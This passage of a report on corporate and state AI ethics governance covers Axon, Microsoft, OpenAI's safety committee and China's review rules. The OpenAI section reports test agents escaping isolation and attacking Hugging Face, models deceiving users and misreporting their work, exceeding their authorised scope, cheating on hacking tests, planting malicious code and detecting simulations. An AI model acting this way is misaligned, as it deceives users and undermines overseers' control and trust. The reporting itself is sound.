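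Axon paused the project at about the same time. According to Barrett, Smith announced the pause on Sunday 5 June, the day before the members published their statement, but he already mentioned members who had chosen to withdraw. He said he had wanted to start a conversation, and called it unfortunate that they had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

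The vote and the private appeals had failed to prevent the announcement. The resignations and wider public criticism helped stop the work within days. But members can resign only once, and those who left no longer saw Axon's plans early.

The nine board members who resigned could still publish because their non-disclosure agreements allowed them to discuss what Axon had made public, which by then included the drones. In January 2023 they released their reasons and their proposed safeguards, so legislators and police forces considering an armed drone can use work that began as confidential advice to one company.

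### The new council, drones and a face recognition trial

In September 2022, Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon (2022) called the council independent, but put one of its vice presidents, Regina Holloway, in charge. The members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. They review a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

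In 2023 The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports had disappeared from the site too, though the Policing Project still hosts them. Axon has since published a report on the new council's work in 2023.

Axon paused its work on armed drones but did not abandon it. By January 2023 Smith was again trying to win public acceptance for the idea, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon end the Taser drone project. The company answered that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share its analysis when The Markup asked. In September 2023 it said it had no Taser drone for sale. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine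 who resigned, told The Markup that the law had to be "a backstop" because companies can ignore ethical advice.

Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with up to 50 officers. They were the first force in the world to test Axon's face recognition cameras, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The cameras compared faces with two watch lists, one of 724 people wanted on serious warrants and another of 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk. Officers received no alerts on duty, so alerts could not prime them during the trial, and trained colleagues reviewed possible matches later. Police hope eventually to use alerts in the field.

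Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. By Axon's own account, the technology still did not meet the board's 2019 condition of working equally well across races. Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" in principle, but this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and local legislators to debate the technology before police adopted it.

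A system fault stopped the matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. As of April 2026, the police still had to report on the trial before taking any further steps. When Axon (2026) announced its newest body camera in October, it promised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models but did not list face recognition among the features.

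The board's published advice did not prevent the Edmonton trial, and Smith's words "at this time" had left Axon free to change course. But because the advice was public, critics could hold Axon to it six years later, after the board was gone. If the members had given the advice privately, it could have been kept secret under their non-disclosure agreements, which covered even products that Axon decided not to build.

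## Microsoft: internal review of sensitive uses

Microsoft, like Google, has its own employees review its riskiest AI projects. The system began with Aether, an internal committee whose name stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. In 2017, the committee's first year, one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI that would need special review before release. The Office of Responsible AI, which is in charge of Microsoft's AI rules, now runs these reviews. In its training material, Microsoft names Aether, the office and the senior leadership team as the central bodies that govern its AI.

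### How a project reaches the reviewers

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers for a Sensitive Uses review. A project needs review if its use could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities (for example, by deciding who gets health care first), cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights (for example, by putting computer vision in public spaces where people gather to protest). Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use, so a product with a harmless purpose may still need review.

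Under the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook, the team building a system makes the first judgment about whether it is a sensitive use by filling in an impact assessment. If it is, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and meet any extra requirements the review imposes. Teams must also check their existing systems against the definitions of sensitive uses at least once a year. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard but kept the reviews. Staff who deal with customers can also refer cases, according to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*.

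The office's specialists then work through the risks with the team, and a review committee with members from several fields discusses the case. An early account, ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, describes how Aether and the office sort cases and pass recommendations to senior leadership. On this account, the process is binding on product teams but advisory to the executives above them. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents meets every quarter and oversees the whole programme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council.

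A separate category, restricted uses, covers AI that the office has already limited by rule. For instance, Microsoft may not deploy another company's AI application if the use falls into a restricted category.

### Conditions and refusals

Most of the decisions Microsoft describes in detail are approvals with safeguards. Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars, because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. The product team tested for these and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It can access only data that the user can open, and it refuses to assess individual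 employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, also went through review. One worry was that users might leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team designed the system to ask follow-up questions and had more than 250 clinicians evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States.

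Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In the best-known case, a California police force wanted face recognition in officers' cars and on their body cameras to scan everyone they stopped. Smith disclosed in April 2019 that Microsoft had turned down the sale. He said the technology had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so its errors would lead police to hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often. Axon's outside board advised against face recognition on body cameras two months later, for similar reasons.

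The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features that year. Like Google, Microsoft does not say how many cases ended in refusal.

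### The Israeli military's phone recordings

In 2025 Microsoft faced a dispute over the Israeli military's use of Azure, the cloud platform through which Microsoft rents out storage and computing power. The military was a large user, and a group of employees and activists called No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting against Microsoft's work for it since 2024. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted a speech by Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and accused Microsoft of helping to kill Palestinians.

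That month Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft and the firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

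On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. The unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but several Israeli sources said the new aim was to store "a million calls an hour".

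The reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes.

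Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. That month, workers, former employees and activists set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Protesters then occupied Smith's office, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

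On 25 September Smith told employees, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore switched off certain subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

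The decision ended at least some of Microsoft's involvement in the project but may have done little to stop the surveillance. Lawfare cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said Unit 8200 had expected the decision and backed up its data. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

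### Why the standing process had not caught it

It is unclear whether anyone referred the Unit 8200 project for a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft's final account of the case, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, does not mention the process. It instead discusses the human rights review that Microsoft conducts before signing certain national security contracts.

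The Sensitive Uses criteria apply to AI, so they probably don't cover an ordinary cloud service such as storing audio files. A team selling storage might have no reason to fill in an AI impact assessment, even if the customer later used AI to transcribe or search the files. A review before the sale would also have missed any use that the customer added afterwards. The yearly recheck could catch such a change only if the team knew about it.

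The process also relies on people close to a project to report it, and in this case they had reasons not to. According to internal documents from 2023, the partnership was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. Another source said that nobody had formally told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary what the data was, but they could easily have guessed because the unit had said it was running out of space for audio files.

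Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters, according to The Decoder's summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Alon Haimovich, who ran the subsidiary, left in May 2026, and several managers responsible for governance there reportedly left too. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* links his departure directly to the review's findings. Microsoft's own summary doesn't mention any departures, but it promises clearer guidance for employees who hold foreign security clearances, which suggests that secrecy rules may have complicated what staff could tell the company.

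Microsoft's explanation puts more weight on customer privacy. The company does not read customers' files in such investigations, and Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. An outside ethics board would face the same limit. A cloud company that searched its customers' data for wrongdoing would create a serious privacy problem.

But privacy only partly explains the failure. Covington never saw the military's files either, yet it found enough in Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages to justify switching services off. Much of that material must have existed in May, when the first review found no breach. By August the reporters had named a particular unit and use, so the investigators knew what to look for. The first review had also involved an outside firm, which suggests that bringing in outsiders was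 not enough without a precise allegation to test.

In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft promised stronger review before national security contracts, periodic checks on how its policies apply as circumstances change, and clearer ways to pass difficult cases to specialists. These promises address several of the gaps, but most have no deadline. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticises Microsoft for the missing deadlines and for saying nothing about remedies for the people under surveillance. A shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks work won just over 26% of the vote in December 2025. Shareholders are due to vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026.

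### A new route for employees' concerns

In November 2025 Smith announced a way for employees to report concerns about how Microsoft develops its technology or how customers use it. They choose "Trusted Technology Review" in the Integrity Portal, the website where staff already report workplace misconduct and legal problems. Reports can be anonymous, and the company's policy against retaliation applies, according to a memo that GeekWire published. A Trusted Technology group follows up on the reports and sends information to other teams when needed.

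This lets an engineer who suspects misuse report it without going through the manager who wants the contract. It could have helped in the Unit 8200 case, where some employees apparently knew more than people at headquarters did. But the memo did not commit Microsoft to answering the reporter by any date, or to giving the reporter a say in what happens next.

Employees may also hesitate to use the new reporting form. Microsoft fired four workers who took part in the 2025 protests, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice argue that the dismissals look like retaliation and could discourage others from speaking up. A company can punish employees for occupying an executive's office and still protect those who file reports. But the investors say that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, before journalists documented them, so staff may doubt that a new form will make managers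 listen.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

In an earlier case, an employee did use the official channels. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. It ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In December 2023 he reported a vulnerability that he believed let users get around DALL-E 3's safeguards and create violent or sexual images. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI.

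Jones then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He said Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. In March he took his findings to the broadcaster CNBC and wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.

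By then Jones was also complaining about harmful images that appeared in response to ordinary prompts, without any trick to defeat the safeguards. The prompt "car accident" could produce a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car, and "pro-choice" produced demons and monsters threatening infants. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

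Microsoft replied that it had investigated Jones's original report and that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in its own image products. OpenAI also said the technique did not bypass its safety systems. In March, Microsoft added that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had encouraged Jones to use its internal reporting channels.

The companies may have been right about the original vulnerability, but they did not address the images that users could generate without a bypass. Within days of the CNBC report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts Jones had highlighted, including "pro choice", but kept the product available. Jones had been reporting problems internally for about three months, but Microsoft made even this limited change only because of the publicity.

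Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, and it runs a bounty programme for some AI flaws. Its security response centre, which investigates such reports, received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, over 600 of which became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of the year's cases as "AI-derived harm", a category separate from conventional security breaches.

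## OpenAI: an advisory council and a board safety committee

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gets nonbinding advice on how its products affect people's mental health from its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside researchers. Its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

### The council and sexual conversations in ChatGPT

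OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* counts eight members. OpenAI's page now names six and doesn't explain the difference. The members include a psychologist who designs digital games for mental health, a researcher who studies how social media affects young people, and a paediatrician who used to run a health foundation.

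In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised the council's members regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It also said, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Axon had promised to consult its board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns, but OpenAI made no such promise and said only that it would share what came out of the work.

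Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some of the advisers about parental controls for ChatGPT, which it had already decided to build. They helped the company choose which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of the messages.

Within hours of OpenAI introducing the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The council's members later opposed the plan outright. Altman had not warned his employees before the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. He argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

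OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access it. According to The Decoder, one member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming deeply attached to the chatbot, and feared that the feature would turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already decided to go ahead, and had told the members so.

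OpenAI estimates users' ages with software, which at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. Around 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would give some 12 million access to sexual conversations. OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the council's objection about minors, because a system that meets industry standards can still give millions of them access.

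OpenAI employees warned of further risks, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the loss of real relationships. The developers also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of sexual abuse. OpenAI planned to limit the first version to text, without sexual images, voice or video.

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It had originally planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of the year and had already delayed it more than once. The company told reporters that it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users" and that internal concerns and technical challenges had also played a part. It said adult mode was still coming. It is unclear whether OpenAI has consulted the council about the feature since then.

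The council probably had little to do with the delay. OpenAI heard its objections in January and carried on, then postponed the feature two months later for reasons that mostly concerned its other products and the state of the software. Public pressure over the council's advice can't have been the cause, because the Journal reported the advice only after the postponement. The members may have contributed to the "internal concerns", and the faulty age check was an example of the problem they had warned about. But their worry about emotional dependence applies to adults too, so even a perfect age check would not remove it. Accepting that argument would have given OpenAI reason to cancel or redesign the feature, but it promised to release it later.

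### How the board committee got its power

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Altman initially led it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. A committee led partly by the chief executive was badly placed to overrule him. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

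The committee's powers became part of a legal agreement a year later. In October 2025 OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they oversee charities, and both set conditions.

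Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. When the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

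This makes the committee a rare example of a binding board. Schuett and colleagues had expected few companies to accept one, and OpenAI accepted one when it needed something from the two states. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The agreements added protection against OpenAI quietly withdrawing those powers. The company can't end the California agreement on its own, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. Google and DeepMind, by contrast, kept their 2014 agreement secret, and no public official had a part in enforcing it.

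The protection is limited, because the nonprofit has to notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement does not expressly require the state's approval. The exact scope of the approval right is not public, because OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns include effects on people's mental health. On that broad reading, the committee could have reviewed adult mode, the product the advisory council opposed, but whether it did is not public.

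The committee is also less independent than its place in the nonprofit suggests. It had four members in late 2025, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Members who sit on both boards therefore review the safety of products they also help manage as a business. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the reorganisation at least one more director would serve only the nonprofit. By September 2026, with about a month left, it had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation. OpenAI had meanwhile appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

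### What the committee has done with it

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Critics could therefore doubt that it had real power. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

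Kolter later testified, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for information or more data had held up a model before the final review many other times, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. Weissman's criticism is therefore too strong, since there is sworn testimony that the committee changed launch dates. But Kolter did not publicly explain which models the committee delayed or why, so it is impossible to tell whether it forced a serious change or mostly asked for a little more time.

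The committee's responsibilities also cover how OpenAI develops models before release. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious failure at this stage. AI agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain describes about 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, with around 700 of them joining the attack. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

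A veto over releases can't prevent an accident in testing. The committee could have demanded better isolation or monitoring beforehand, but only if it knew about the earlier warning signs, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it told the members. The company later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff hired to help them. The California agreement entitles the nonprofit to the employees and resources it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about how much is reasonable, so the nonprofit has the power to fix any shortage of staff.

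OpenAI's public accounts of its next large decisions do not mention the board safety committee. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that it had paused some internal work on it. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the rulebook OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

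By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level and that its new safeguards were good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached that level, but the framework still dated from April 2025 and did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. Whoever reviewed the release therefore had no published standard to apply. The company has said it will revise the framework.

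### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed the report the same day. OpenAI had built the model to handle harder tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra.

In OpenAI's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The tests also showed that it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how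 it told users about its work. These faults are worse together because a user may never find out that an agent exceeded its instructions if it then misreports what it did.

GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse at staying within its authorised scope, which OpenAI had considered a strength of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published less than four weeks earlier, reported that GPT-6 Astra did this better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

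On the day OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reported that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code in their projects. The institute noted that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI's tests missed problems in a model it had already released, so its strict decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is only limited evidence that those tests are reliable.

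It is not public who made the decision or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. Jain explained the decision to the press, but neither Jain's published remarks nor the company's confirmation mentioned the committee. According to Alex Goryachev's summary of the process under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the committee oversees them. Managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee had to vote, or the committee may have asked for the delay, as it had twice before. The committee may also have influenced the decision without acting, if managers expected it to refuse. The decision shows that someone at OpenAI could stop a nearly finished model on safety grounds, but it is not evidence that the committee used its veto.

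OpenAI dropped the model just before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to its competitor Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to a private company making it, because the company profits from having the best model on the market, its competitors might not show the same restraint, and the public has to trust its account of the tests. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

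A government would need access to unreleased models and people skilled enough to test them. OpenAI already has both, which is a practical reason to involve its staff in the assessment, but not to leave the final decision to them. The committee was supposed to address part of Jackson's objection, since its members must put safety ahead of profit. But they can hardly reassure the public about a decision if nobody knows whether they made it.

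OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model and try to correct the faults. On 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had therefore reduced how often its models overstepped their instructions, but had not fully solved their incomplete reporting to users.

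### Departures among ethics and safety staff

Part-time directors depend on employees to test models and tell them about problems. Several of the people responsible for this work at OpenAI left or changed jobs in 2026. Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, one of several prominent departures within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

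Later that month, OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI published a preparedness assessment of GPT-6.2 in November, so the work did not stop. But a separate team can give its managers, and through them the committee, a view from outside the group building the model. That is harder if its members join the groups whose models they assess, and it is unclear where OpenAI moved them.

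## China: ethics committees required by rule

China requires ethics review for organisations whose AI work carries certain ethical risks, whereas OpenAI accepted its binding committee in a deal with two states. China's requirement rests on two sets of rules, one of which has covered all of science and technology since December 2023. The other, which ten government departments issued in spring 2026, covers only AI. Both are in force, although their titles include the word "trial".

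### The general rules of 2023

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) apply to research on people and laboratory animals, and to other work that could create ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on "sensitive" areas of ethics, but the measures do not define "sensitive". Other organisations can decide for themselves whether they need a committee.

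A committee has at least seven members, who serve for up to five years at a time. They must include specialists in the field, people with a background in ethics or law, both men and women, and members from other organisations, though the measures set no minimum number of outsiders. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision, so a project needs four votes when five members attend.

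The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend or end work it has approved. A team that starts without approval breaks the rules, so the committee's decisions are binding, much like those of a medical research committee.

Seven kinds of research need approval from both the committee and a panel of experts convened by the government. Four are in biology and medicine, including research that alters the genes of human embryos. The other three are in AI, and the 2026 measures include them almost unchanged.

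### Which organisations need a committee

The AI measures are dated 20 March 2026, and the government published them in early April. *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin on official integrity, reprints the Chinese text, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation. The measures apply to AI research and development in China if the work could endanger people's lives, health or dignity, disturb public order, or harm the environment or sustainable development. The 2023 measures apply to anything the AI measures leave open, such as committee size and voting rules.

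The duty to set up an ethics committee applies to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. In August 2025 the government published a draft for comment, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), which required committees only of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". The final text dropped that condition and refers instead to the 2023 rule on sensitive research.

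Geopolitechs concludes that every organisation developing AI now needs a committee, but the measures seem to impose a narrower duty, because they refer to the 2023 rule and set out what organisations without a committee should do. Those organisations must still get a review for any project the measures cover.

The committee must include experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. The organisation has to provide staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently.

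An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, must hire an outside service centre to do the review, and so must a developer who belongs to no organisation. Provincial authorities and ministries supervise these centres and can set them up at existing institutions. Each centre needs full-time staff who can carry out reviews. The final text, unlike the draft, also bars a centre from re-examining a project it has already reviewed. The centres should help small companies most, since a start-up may struggle to find seven suitable committee members.

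### From application to decision

Before starting work, the person in charge of a project applies to the committee or service centre with three documents. The first is a project plan, which covers the purpose, funding and staff, how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. The second is a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The third is a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

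Under the draft, applicants had to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as intended use. The final text mentions only the expected application. This is a loss, because people often cause harm with AI by using it in ways its makers did not plan. Microsoft's internal criteria include foreseeable misuse. A Chinese committee can still ask about misuse, but applicants no longer have to raise it.

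The reviewers then choose a procedure. Most projects that carry more than everyday risk go to a full meeting, where outside advisers may speak but not vote. Two members are enough to review and approve a low-risk project, a small change to an approved plan or a routine follow-up. If either member objects or has doubts, the case moves to a full meeting, so the two cannot refuse a project on their own. In a public emergency, the reviewers should normally finish within 72 hours.

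Six criteria guide the review:

- **Human well-being:** whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how the developers chose their training data, and whether they have guarded against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs connects with the software that manages ride-hailing drivers and food couriers.
- **Control and reliability:** whether the system can cope with extreme conditions, and whether users can intervene in its operation.
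- **Transparency:** whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and use technical means to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability:** whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the developers adequately protect personal data.

The draft had no separate heading for privacy and placed human well-being last, in an item that also covered staff qualifications.

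These criteria cover what reviewers should ask but not what answers are good enough. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in industry and information technology, wants developers to turn them into measurable indicators. More detailed guidance has begun to appear for particular fields. In August 2026, a national ethics body published guidance on AI in medical imaging, described in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026). Under the guidance, developers should check that an algorithm gives reproducible results across machines, hospitals and groups of patients, and should anonymize patients' data so that nobody can re-identify them. Guidance on developing intelligent robots had also been published by 1 December, according to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (新华网, 2026).

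The committee or centre has 30 days from accepting an application to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or refuse it. It can extend the deadline in complicated cases but must set a new one. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant has three working days to appeal to the same reviewers. If they find the grounds sufficient, they must decide again within seven working days.

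After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the reviewers normally check the project at least every 12 months. They can suspend or end it if necessary.

### Expert re-examination of high-risk work

Three kinds of AI development need the second stage:

- Systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
- Algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness".
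- Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

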